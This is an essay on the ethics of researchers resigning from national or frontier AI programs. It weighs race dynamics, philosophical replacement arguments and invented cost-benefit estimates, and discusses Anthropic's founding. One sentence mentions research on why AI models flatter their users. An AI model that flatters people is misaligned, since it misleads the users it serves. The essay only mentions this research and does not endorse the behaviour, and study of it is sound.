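The usual objection to a refusal by every qualified researcher in a country is that a rival state would continue, gain the lead and use it less scrupulously. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. If states are in the same position, a refusal in one country gives up the lead without making the world safer.

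The argument depends on the rival being close behind and not needing the leader for its progress. Suppose one country's program would finish a powerful system in 36 months and its rival's in 39. If mass resignations delay the first program by six months, the rival finishes first. If the rival needed 48 months, the first program would still win after the delay, and the world would have six more months to prepare.

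The rival might also slow down if it was copying the leader. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's. Willison reports that he also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which train a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The more a rival relies on distillation, the more a delay to the leading model would delay it too. A rival with its own research and enough chips would be less affected.

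The argument also assumes that the rival would not respond to restraint with restraint. The Strategic Defense Initiative provides some evidence on this. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to eliminate nuclear weapons in stages by 2000 if the United States accepted significant limits on the program, according to Physics Today. Some analysts dismissed the offer as propaganda. If he meant it, the Soviet Union was willing to give up a great deal for American restraint, which is hard to explain if it would simply have taken advantage of that restraint.

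But Gorbachev offered an exchange, and the American program gave him a reason to make one. Researchers who resign can't demand anything from the other side in return, and if they leave their government with less to trade, they could make a deal harder to reach. They could avoid this by asking their government to slow down only if the rival does too, as long as each government can check what the other is doing. A pledge among researchers in both countries would be more difficult. More than 12,000 people worldwide eventually signed the missile-defense boycott, but the foreign countries Science for the People lists were Japan, Canada and England, all American allies.

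Someone who mainly fears that the rival would misuse a powerful system has good reason to worry about who finishes first. Who finishes first matters less to someone who expects that neither government could control the system. For her, a six-month delay at home is valuable only if it delays the first such system anywhere, so it is nearly worthless if the rival finishes when the home program would have.

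The danger of helping a rival win is a much more serious objection to a mass departure that delays a program by six months than to one researcher's departure that delays it by only a day or so. The mass departure clearly makes a difference, while the single departure would decide the race only if the race were extraordinarily close. People sometimes tell a researcher both that her leaving would make no difference and that it would help the rival win, but at most one of these claims is likely to be true.

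## If someone else would do the work anyway, is it still wrong to do it?

Suppose the agency can replace a researcher the same day with someone just as able, so the program builds the same system on the same date whether she stays or leaves. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether that makes it acceptable for her to do the work, and the question is still open. Most of their examples come from weapons research and the arms trade.

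### George and the weapons laboratory

In an example from Bernard Williams, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. Poor health rules out many kinds of work, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a contemporary with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

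If George accepted the job, his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. He should therefore take it according to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams pairs George with Jim, a traveler who comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty, so a utilitarian would say he should shoot.

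The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) points out that Williams never claimed George would be wrong to accept, and that he thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, though many readers take the two stories as proof that utilitarianism gives wrong answers. Williams objected to the way utilitarians reach these answers, and to their finding them obvious. They compare a world in which George makes the weapons with a world in which his rival does, and it doesn't matter to them whose act it is. Williams thought that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George would be making chemical weapons if he took the job, whereas by refusing he would only fail to prevent someone else from making them.

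Philosophers call this the integrity objection. Williams used "integrity" to mean a kind of wholeness, in which people act from the commitments they have built their lives around. If George must give up his opposition to chemical warfare whenever doing so would have better consequences, then he must work in a weapons laboratory just because his rival would otherwise do the work with enthusiasm.

A utilitarian might answer that George's misery in the job also counts, and could outweigh the benefits of taking it. Williams thought a consistent utilitarian couldn't say this. If taking the job is right, George's guilt about it is a mistake, and it would be odd to let a mistaken feeling decide the matter. Williams compared this to a society where most people are prejudiced against a small and harmless minority. If irrational discomfort counts, enough of it could justify expelling the minority.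 He thought anyone who decides entirely by utilitarian calculations has lost touch with what it is to act on their own convictions, and he didn't want utilitarians to respond by adding integrity to the calculations.

Even if someone else would do the work, the objection gives a researcher in a national AI program a reason not to treat that fact as decisive. But it doesn't establish that she should leave. It also doesn't distinguish good commitments from bad ones, since an engineer devoted to beating the rival state has commitments too. George is presumably also committed to his children, so he might take the job without betraying himself. And the objection offers little help to someone who has doubts about her program but no settled conviction against it.

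### Small contributions that add up

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, took the consequentialist view that acts should be judged only by their results. The paper opens with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did not do this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't.

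According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, Glover held that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. But he thought people often wrongly conclude that their acts make no difference, sometimes because they compare what they can do with the size of the whole problem. A donation that saves one person doesn't end a famine, but it matters enormously to that person. Similarly, an engineer who fixes a fault in a targeting system may save a family without changing the kind of program she works for.

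People also treat a contribution that nobody can notice as zero. In Glover's example, 100 villagers each have 100 beans for lunch, and 100 bandits rob them. If each bandit took one villager's lunch, each would have harmed somebody. Suppose instead that each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers have nothing to eat. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one whole lunch. He called this the principle of divisibility. It applies where harm builds up gradually, but not where there is a sharp cutoff, as in an election, where extra votes for a candidate who has already won change nothing.

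Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), an earlier version of the notes, records a student's doubt that this is enough to make an act wrong. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the city's dirty air, but each person's share of the harm is very small. The bandits' shares are large only because there are as many bandits as victims. In a national AI program, the share depends on how bad the harm could be. Suppose a program with 300 researchers has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, or about 33 per researcher. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small share of a possible catastrophe can be serious. The share is a way of assigning responsibility and doesn't mean that one resignation would save 33 people.

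Some philosophers think the bandits have a point, because a harm that nobody can detect may not be a harm at all. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, answers them with a proof. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and every raised hand turns up a "discomfort machine" by one level. The victim feels nothing at level 0 and horrible discomfort at level 1,000, but can't tell any two neighboring levels apart. Each person reasons that raising a hand can't make the victim worse off, and is therefore permissible. This reasoning relies on two claims:

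1. No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
2. If only the victim's well-being is at stake, and an act can't leave the victim worse off whatever happens, the act is permissible.

To show that these can't both be true, Elga compares two lotteries with 1,000 equally likely tickets. In the mild lottery, ticket 1 sets the machine to level 0, ticket 2 to level 1, and so on up to level 999 for ticket 1,000. In the harsh lottery, every ticket sets the machine one level higher, so the levels run from 1 to 1,000. Whichever ticket comes up, the victim ends up only one level higher under the harsh lottery, which is no worse according to the first claim. The second claim then implies that choosing the harsh lottery for the victim is permissible.

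But both lotteries give the victim the same chance, one in 1,000, of each level from 1 to 999. They differ only in the remaining ticket, which brings no discomfort in the mild lottery and horrible discomfort in the harsh one. The harsh lottery is clearly worse for the victim, so choosing it is wrong when nothing else is at stake. At least one of the two claims must be false.

The bandits and the hand-raisers each add something to a total, whereas a replacement takes someone else's place and leaves the total the same. If the next person in line will raise a hand in your place, the machine ends up at the same level whatever you do, and you don't need the claim about undetectable steps to say that you changed nothing. Elga's proof therefore doesn't affect the argument from replacement. It also doesn't establish which of the two claims is false, so someone who relies on the second can give up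 the first. Elga's proof and the bandits are a good answer to a researcher who says she is only one of 300, but not to one who says the agency would hire someone else tomorrow.

### When the difference really disappears

Some people respond to the argument from replacement by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover didn't find this convincing, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. The results of everyone lying would differ from the results of everyone lying only to prevent a murder. Similarly, a researcher would get different answers depending on whether she described herself as helping a government build dangerous technology or as doing a job that someone else would otherwise do, while objecting to its worst features.

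Glover looked instead for effects that people overlook. One, which he called a spiral, occurs when a political party loses votes, starts to look hopeless, and so loses more. Voting for a party that will lose anyway can therefore be worthwhile. A resignation can set off others in the same way. He found arguments from fairness less convincing. He said that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, but someone who doesn't vote burdens nobody. The Pomona notes object that not doing one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. If several researchers give up their salaries to press for a safer program, a colleague who agrees with them but keeps hers may be treating them unfairly, even if her resignation would have added nothing.

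The Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn made the case for refusing when he wrote that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Glover discussed Williams's objection as the Solzhenitsyn principle. A consequentialist like Glover can't accept the principle as it stands, because if the lie will dominate the world anyway, refusing to tell it protects nobody and only keeps the refuser's own record clean.

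He could still defend many refusals by their side effects. Acts of moral independence, he wrote, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Williams doubted that George could have much such effect, because few people would hear of his decision and most of them would already have made up their minds. They may both be right about different cases. A chemist who quietly turns down a job influences almost nobody, but a researcher whose colleagues know why she left may make it easier for them to object.

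Glover also considered whether it would be dangerous for people to believe that an act is fine if it makes no difference, since they could use bad versions of the argument to excuse almost anything. A consequentialist might then want to keep the principle secret from most people. But the managers of a government program have an interest in spreading it. Five qualified people might each take a post because one of the other four would otherwise take it. Each would be right about the others, but the post would be easy to fill partly because all five accept the argument.

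### Contributing without changing the outcome

The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that Solzhenitsyn's line rested on a confusion. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that nobody can be implicated in a wrong without causally contributing to it. Principals commit the wrong themselves, and accomplices contribute to it through what the principals do. Someone who hires a hitman is a cause of the death, but the hitman is the killer. If an army used an AI model to commit a crime, an engineer who had helped build the model would be an accomplice at most, and only if her work had contributed to the crime.

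Gardner argues that people aren't cleared of wrongdoing just because the crime would have happened without them, since a contribution doesn't have to change how many wrongs there are. Suppose someone lends a burglar tools, and the burglar uses them to break in although he could have managed without them. The lender contributed to the burglary because the tools helped with it. If the burglar had left them in his van, the lender would only have tried to help.

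Gardner argues that arms dealers can't justify a sale merely by saying, as they often do, that somebody else would make it if they didn't. A dealer who enters the market may leave the total number of deals unchanged, because his deals replace his competitors', but Gardner holds that he has to answer for his own deals in a way that he doesn't have to answer for theirs. He could offer the deals he prevented as a justification only if preventing them was his reason for dealing, which rules out a dealer who is in it for the money.

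Gardner is inclined to think that avoiding wrongdoing is everyone's concern, whoever would commit it, and he doesn't think people should care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. He imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people unless their captive tortures one, and suggests that the captive would be justified in torturing the one. On this view, a researcher could be justified in staying to keep a more dangerous person out of her post. She could test whether that is her real reason by asking whether she would resign if a more careful colleague wanted the job.

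Gardner's condition about motives is open to objection. Suppose two evaluators do equally careful work, one to keep a reckless rival out of the job and the other for the pay. The people the program might harm are just as safe with either. The second evaluator perhaps deserves less credit, but it would be strange to tell her to quit and let the rival in. The condition seems better suited to judging someone's excuse than to deciding what they should do.

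### The case for taking part

MacAskill's case for taking a controversial job and donating the pay is also a reply to the objection that his graduate, Sophie, would wrong the people the job harms. If her replacement at the petrochemical company would cause at least as much pollution, nobody is worse off because she takes the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. If the world's poorest people understood this, every one of them would want her to take it. Anyone who says she should refuse for the victims' sake has to explain why the victims would prefer her to accept.

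Sometimes who does a job affects who is harmed. As a financial trader, Sophie would make different trades from her replacement, so some people would lose who otherwise wouldn't have. MacAskill relies here on the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it. He compares Sophie to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people toward one, provided she does less harm than her replacement would. If she does as much harm or more, the good her donations do has to far outweigh the harm she causes.

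Military AI is more like the trader's case. Two engineers would make different mistakes, so a system that misidentifies targets would kill different people depending on which of them worked on it. Someone therefore usually ends up worse off because a particular engineer took the job. But before anyone knows whom the mistakes will harm, each person's risk may be no higher with her than with her replacement.

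MacAskill's strongest historical example is Oskar Schindler, the munitions maker who saved 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks Schindler should have run his factories for the Nazis even if he could instead have escaped and saved far fewer people. If working for an immoral organization were always wrong, it would be hard to explain why nearly everyone admires Schindler.

MacAskill answers Williams with the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. Engels opposed capitalism, but MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it on principle. The integrity objection also does not apply to people who lack a deep commitment against the work, or whose commitment rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate oil companies only because they usually harm the climate. If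 working for one would let her do more to protect the climate, taking the job would serve her deeper commitment. MacAskill still accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George.

Neither example helps most people who work on a national AI program. Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly, unlike a researcher who delivers a good model on schedule. Engels is a closer match for someone who gives away her pay, but he didn't think his firm's products might cause a catastrophe. In his paper, MacAskill also considers only which career an altruistic person has most reason to choose. He doesn't claim that anyone is obliged to take a controversial job, or that such a job is fine for someone who keeps the money.

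Another argument for taking part, which doesn't depend on donations, is that refusing may let in someone who would do much more harm. Philosophers have discussed this as the problem of worse actors. Suppose George knew that his rival would develop a weapon that killed millions, and that he himself would not. It seems wrong to tell him to ignore this because the rival would be the one responsible for the deaths. But if the rival would only finish the same weapon a day sooner, it seems equally wrong to say that George must spend his career on chemical weapons to delay it by one day.

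On a middle view, taking part becomes more permissible the worse the replacement would behave, and might become a duty if the replacement would be bad enough by comparison. Taking part is still objectionable, so whoever does it takes on further duties. She should say openly that the work is bad, do it in the least harmful way she can, press for rules that would stop worse people from doing it, and help to compensate anyone it harms. The view makes an exception for the most horrible acts, which nobody is obliged to commit, even to keep out someone worse.

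The Canadian oil company Talisman faced this problem in Sudan, where the government was using oil money to fight a civil war. Human rights campaigners pressed Talisman hard to leave, and in the early 2000s it sold its share of the project to India's state oil company, over which the campaigners had less influence. Talisman might have done less harm by staying, but any company could claim that its competitors would do more harm and keep collecting the profits.

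The middle view leaves open how large the gap has to be. It also gives employers a way to keep their staff. A manager who tells a reluctant evaluator that a zealot will get her job gives her a moral reason to stay, and he may choose the zealot himself. She would have to judge whether the threat is credible and whether her replacement would be worse, which is often far from clear.

### When nobody is worse off but the act is still wrong

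In a 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd briefly replies to the claim that an act is fine if the harm would happen anyway. It is still wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman would have, even though the victim is hardly any worse off. If most people are right to condemn the shooting, an act can't be permissible just because it makes nobody worse off.

This example involves replacement by another person rather than tiny contributions, so it applies to the researcher whose agency would hire someone else tomorrow, although she isn't shooting anyone. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses variations on Williams's story of Jim that help show how widely the example applies. Many people who don't judge acts only by their results still think Jim may shoot one villager to save nineteen. But they don't think he may save the villagers by killing someone in the next village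 whom the soldiers had no plan to harm. So it matters to them that the one villager would have died anyway.

In another variation, by the philosopher Victor Tadros, the soldier plans to kill only one villager. If Jim does it instead, he gets some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off and Jim gains something, but killing the villager is surely wrong. The fact that a harm would happen anyway seems to help justify an act only if the act also does something important for others. A researcher's salary is more like the jelly beans than like saving nineteen lives, though it may matter a great deal to someone in George's position.

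Christensen also notes that Jim has to kill the villager to get his reward, whereas an arms seller who only wants money gets it even if rebels destroy the weapons on delivery. An engineer's salary doesn't depend on anyone being harmed either, so the case against her is weaker than the case against Jim. Even so, Christensen suggests that such a seller shows disrespect by treating other people's danger as a chance to profit. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but by making it easier to bear. An evaluator who makes a weapon less likely to hit civilians may be more like the funeral director, and an engineer who only makes it cheaper may be more like the arms seller.

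In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought tear gas from the United States. Christensen replies that the existence of another willing seller isn't enough to show that a sale makes no difference. One would also have to know how much the other seller could supply, when, and at what price. If Britain sells more cheaply, the buyer can spend the savings on more weapons. The same caution applies to a researcher who knows that other people want her job but doesn't know what they can do or what the agency would have to pay them.

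Christensen then offers a reply that holds even if the regime would have got the same weapons anyway. When a government offers weapons to a brutal regime, the regime's victims can reasonably take this as a sign that their lives count for little. He calls the resulting injury an expressed harm. A British sale may replace an American one, but each country's offer is a separate insult, so if three countries offer tear gas and only one sells it, the protesters have been insulted three times. A consequentialist has to count these insults, because they make people's lives worse.

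This seems right, but being insulted is usually a much smaller harm than being gassed, and Christensen accepts that the benefits of a sale could outweigh the insult. Victims also have to know about an offer to be hurt by it. The argument therefore gives companies a stronger reason to withdraw than it gives their employees, because people abroad can see a company's public bid for a military AI contract but not an engineer's quiet decision to keep her job on a classified project.

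### What a researcher in a national program should conclude

If a researcher believes her program will probably use its system to do something wrong, what she should do depends on which view she accepts and on who would replace her.

| View | If the replacement would do the same | If the replacement would do much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism (Glover) | She may stay or leave, unless side effects or her next job tip the balance | She must stay, unless she would do more good by leaving |
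| Integrity (Williams) | She may leave if the work conflicts with her deepest commitments | She may still have good reason to leave, but staying could be right |
| Complicity (Gardner) | She must leave unless something else justifies her contribution | She may stay if her reason is to keep the worse person out |
| The middle view | She should leave unless the work does some other important good | She may stay, and might have to if the gap is enormous |

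Williams offered no rule, so his row is only an interpretation of what his objection implies. The entries for Gardner and the middle view apply only if the work is wrong. If the program is risky but defensible, perhaps because it protects the country from a real threat, there may be no wrong for her to be complicit in. She could still leave, but these views wouldn't require it.

Christensen's argument adds a reason to leave, but not a decisive one. The hitman example applies most strongly to someone whose own work is close to the harm, such as an officer who would use an AI system to pick people to kill. If the killing is unjustified, he must refuse, even if a colleague would give the same order a minute later. The example applies much less strongly to a researcher who improves a general model that the military may or may not use.

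Consequentialism can require her to leave even if her replacement would be identical. If the program loses nothing when she leaves, and she could do useful work elsewhere, staying wastes her time. A consequentialist who tells her that leaving is pointless has compared the program with and without her, but hasn't considered what else she could be doing.

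## How can a researcher estimate what leaving would change?

A researcher can combine the effects of leaving in one sum:

net effect of leaving = (work withheld × harm per unit of work) − scrupulous decisions lost + effect on others + effect of the next job

A positive sum favors leaving over staying. Every term in it needs the same unit, such as the harm of the program finishing its system one day sooner. If 36 equally productive people are building the system, each brings the finish about ten days closer in a year, so a year of one person's work does about ten units of harm. The sum should also cover a fixed period that ends when the researcher would have left anyway.

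| Part of the sum | What it means | Evidence she could gather |
|---|---|---|
| Work withheld | Work the program loses after a replacement has made up some of it | How long recent vacancies lasted, whether managers cut any, how good the runner-up on the shortlist was |
| Harm per unit of work | Harm that one unit of her work does, or good if the figure is negative | Which milestones depended on her work, what the customer plans to do with the system |
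| Scrupulous decisions lost | Harm she would prevent and her replacement would not | Emails and minutes that show decisions she changed |
| Effect on others | What colleagues, legislators and the public do differently because she left | How people reacted to earlier departures from the same program |
| Effect of the next job | Good she does there beyond what another hire would have done, minus any harm she adds | Whom the new employer would hire instead |

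A researcher can use the formula for lost work to estimate how much work her leaving would withhold. She can check that estimate against her last long vacation by finding out what stalled while she was away and what her stand-in approved that she would have questioned. Her estimate of the harm per unit of work depends on her judgment of the whole program, because hiring records don't measure it. The effect on others can be negative, for example if managers respond to her resignation by keeping other doubters out of meetings.

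### An engineer with a fixed headcount

Suppose an engineer does capabilities work for an agency with a fixed number of posts. All the numbers here are invented. A year of her work does 10 units of harm, and her replacement would be 90 percent as productive, so leaving prevents 1 unit. Leaving also loses 0.3 units of good, because she occasionally reports a problem that her replacement would ignore, but it adds 0.2 by making a few colleagues more careful. She then joins an independent testing institute, where she does 4 units of good a year. Another applicant would have done half of that, so her move adds 2. The net effect is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 2 = 2.9, so she should leave.

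The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Net effect of leaving |
|---|---|
| None | +2.9 |
| Her replacement is exactly as productive | +1.9 |
| The agency leaves her post empty | +11.9 |
| Her reports of problems matter five times as much | +1.7 |
| She takes a year off instead of joining the institute | +0.9 |
| She does the same work at a lab that hires everyone qualified | −9.1 |

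Of these cases, only the move to the lab makes leaving more harmful than staying. The agency replaces nearly all of her work, but the lab would not have hired anyone in her place, so she adds almost a full person's work to the field. A new job that did about a tenth as much harm as her present one would be enough to cancel the benefit of leaving. Leaving could also be more harmful if her replacement were at least a fifth more productive than she is, but that is unlikely unless she has stopped trying. When an agency can easily replace someone, the largest effect of leaving may come from her next job.

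### Where people go next

Many people who leave a frontier lab go to another one. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. Zeki found that 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Most of them probably didn't leave in protest, but someone who leaves on principle will receive offers from the same companies.

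Zeki also found that the number of people in such jobs was growing by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. Companies growing this fast are unlikely to have a fixed number of posts, so a researcher who joins one probably adds more work than she displaces. Zeki relied on public information, which may miss some staff.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract but didn't move to a competitor. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* he says that he didn't contact competing labs, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and was unemployed when he wrote the essay. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean left Google with three well-known colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. A new company can hire people and raise money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so its founders may affect the field far more than they would by changing employers.

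A researcher with a security clearance may find it easiest to move to another contractor on the same program, in which case the program would keep most of her work. But her clearance could also make her unusually useful to a government body that tests classified systems, because few outside testers could take her place. Fortune (2024) suggested that agencies could attract disillusioned AI staff by offering work in the public interest.

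Other former lab staff have found work outside the companies that build AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and started a forecasting group, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends badly. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy, founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, leads METR, which tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own.

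Former insiders are hard to replace in such jobs because few other people know how a lab makes decisions. But the work can backfire, since a vivid forecast of very powerful AI might persuade a government to hurry.

A person can also leave the field altogether. Mrinank Sharma, who had studied how AI could help bioterrorists and why models flatter their users, left Anthropic to write poetry, according to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*. Leaving the field ends any harm he might have done through AI work, but if his research was reducing the danger, the field also lost that benefit.

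### Did the founding of Anthropic make AI safer?

Anthropic's founders had far more effect through their work at Anthropic than by depriving OpenAI of their work. Dario Amodei was central to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. He and his sister Daniela left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*.

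Press accounts describe both a dispute over principle and a struggle for control. OpenAI's leaders had discussed whether it might one day sell human-level AI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei found this unacceptable, but Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, did not. Amodei also tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, OpenAI rejected Amodei's two conditions for staying, which were that he report directly to the board and never work with Brockman again.

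Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful. OpenAI did adopt a policy on dangerous abilities after Anthropic published one. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms when that was expensive, which Turner cites as a case of a company putting ethics ahead of profit.

Critics in the effective altruism movement reply that the founders sped up AI from the start and gave poor safety reasons for doing so. They also accuse the company of opposing regulation that would have slowed everyone down. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, competing hard with each other and trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies.

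The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened without Anthropic. OpenAI set off much of the commercial rush when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google and Meta had the money to join the rush with or without Anthropic. Even modest improvements in safety could justify founding the company if the race would have been almost as fast anyway, but the improvements would have to be much larger if OpenAI would have moved more slowly without a rival led by its own former staff.

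Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he is wary of arguments that rely on the company doing the right thing at great commercial cost. The Pentagon dispute is some evidence that it would do so, but one case isn't enough to tell what it would do if safety required it to stop building frontier models.

Anthropic almost certainly added to the AI race, since it builds some of the most capable models and recruits many of the best researchers. There is less evidence that it made other companies' models safer, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. A group that leaves a national AI program to start a more careful contractor would face the same problem, because the state might simply gain another supplier.

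### An evaluator who can delay a release

The evaluator described earlier recommends delaying three of every ten borderline releases, her replacement would recommend delaying one, and managers accept half of the recommendations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her program has ten such releases a year and each delay prevents 6 units of harm. Her leaving would then mean one fewer delay a year, and so 6 more units of harm. Her routine test reports help the program launch its systems, which does 2 units of harm a year, but her replacement would do 90 percent of that work, so leaving would prevent only 0.2 units. A public resignation would do 1 unit of good, and a job at an independent testing organization would add 1.5. The net effect of leaving is −6 + 0.2 + 1 + 1.5 = −3.3, so she should stay.

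| Change | Net effect of leaving |
|---|---|
| None | −3.3 |
| The program leaves her post empty | −4.5 |
| Her resignation affects others twice as much | −2.3 |
| Her next job does twice as much good | −1.8 |
| Managers accept only one recommendation in ten | +1.5 |
| Her replacement recommends just as many delays | +2.7 |

Her answer depends on how many delays the program would lose if she left. If managers accept fewer than about 23 percent of recommendations, she should leave, even though she is far more scrupulous than her replacement. She can check the acceptance rate by reading the minutes of past release decisions. The engineer would learn more by comparing job offers.

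### Leaving now or at a limit set in advance

Suppose new managers take over the evaluator's program, and she thinks they are equally likely to accept half of her recommendations or only a tenth. Averaged over the two possibilities, the net effect of leaving is −0.9, so she should stay for now. If they reject her next recommendation, the net effect is −0.2, and leaving is still slightly worse than staying. If they reject the one after that too, the chance that they accept only a tenth rises to 76 percent, and the net effect becomes +0.4. She could therefore decide today to leave after two rejections in a row, which would take about eight months at three recommendations a year.

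Waiting makes sense for her because she is doing some good and will soon know more. The engineer gains nothing by waiting unless a better job is about to open. On the numbers above, each six months she stays means a loss of about 1.5 units.

The main reason to set a limit in advance is that people can get used to almost anything if it happens gradually. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* defines a principle as something you commit to beforehand so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. Turner, who wrote it, decided to leave when Google signed the Pentagon deal. He thinks he would otherwise have stayed a few more months. If he is right, leaving over the deal withheld only a few months of his work.

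Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, took the opposite view in an interview that Turner quotes. He said it wasn't realistic to fix such lines years ahead, because people would probably draw them in the wrong places. This is a good objection to a rigid rule about a technology that changes every few months. It is less persuasive against a rule that a researcher writes for the next year and then revises, as long as she doesn't revise it just when it would require her to leave.

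Vague limits are easy to evade. "I will leave if the agency deploys the model without an outside test" is easier to apply than "I will leave if the agency stops taking safety seriously". One Anthropic employee wrote a list of "hard" limits, which apply if a particular event happens, and "soft" limits, which require judgment. The list included severe or willful violations of the company's safety policy. After Anthropic rewrote that policy in 2026, a critic asked what would count as a violation if the rewrite didn't.

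A researcher could also regularly review whether to stay. In *When would you leave Anthropic?*, lovkush recalls a capabilities researcher from the company objecting at a house party that colleagues would just copy and paste a standard list of public red lines. lovkush suggested that researchers instead declare every six months that they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. Researchers could copy that too, but lovkush thought few would post it without having done the thinking. Someone on a classified project may be unable to publish her limits, but she could give them to a colleague with the same clearance.

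### Pay, loyalty and clean hands

A researcher who wants to stay may exaggerate how many bad decisions she prevents, because preventing them is a respectable reason to keep a well-paid job. One who feels guilty is more likely to exaggerate the harm her work does and the attention her resignation will get. She may also avoid asking who will replace her, because the answer could spoil her relief at no longer taking part.

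In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee said the value of their shares hardly affected their judgment, and they never noticed themselves thinking about it when they argued for something costly to the company. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee thought the social environment and a stable, high-status job were stronger influences. That is plausible, but hard for someone inside that environment to check.

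Carlsmith accepted shares for the time being, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. Low spending doesn't remove the incentive to stay, but it means he won't have to stay to pay a mortgage. A pension that depends on years of service could give a government scientist a similar incentive to stay.

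Loyalty and habit also keep people in jobs. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, says in First Round Review's *Grit or Quit* that the persistence that gets people through hard times also keeps them doing things that aren't worthwhile. She was advising company founders and gave no data on researchers. Still, a researcher can test for habit by imagining that she left last month and the agency has offered her the job back on the same terms. If she would refuse, habit may be keeping her there. To test for guilt, she can ask whether she would advise a friend in the same post to resign.

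### When the numbers can't decide

The evaluator's figures are less certain than her sum suggests. Suppose the delays she would give up by leaving could be worth 1.2 to 9 units, the effect on others −0.5 to 3, and the next job 0 to 3. The net effect of leaving is then between −9.3 and +5, a range too wide to be much use to her. But if she learns from the minutes that the delays are worth 5 to 7 units, the range narrows to between −7.3 and +1.2, which mostly favors staying. She should therefore look for the missing evidence before she gives up on the estimate.

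The engineer may not be able to find out this way whether her program will start a catastrophe or protect her country from one. With a fixed headcount, this uncertainty matters little. If her work does 10 units of good instead of 10 units of harm, the net effect of leaving falls from +2.9 to +0.9, so she should still take the testing job. If the agency couldn't replace her, the net effect could be anywhere from −8.1 to +11.9, and the estimate wouldn't help her decide until she had judged whether the program was good or harmful.

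Tiny chances of enormous outcomes can also make the estimate useless. Suppose the engineer includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that by staying she will prevent a disaster worth 100,000 units. This adds 10 units to the case for staying and reverses her answer. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds only 1 unit and she should still leave. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by thinking about them, so she shouldn't base her decision on either one.

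If the researcher's estimate still supports both staying and leaving, she can reasonably decide based on moral reasons that don't depend on outcomes. She might also prefer a step she can undo, such as a transfer or a few months of unpaid leave, especially if resigning would mean losing a clearance that takes months to regain.
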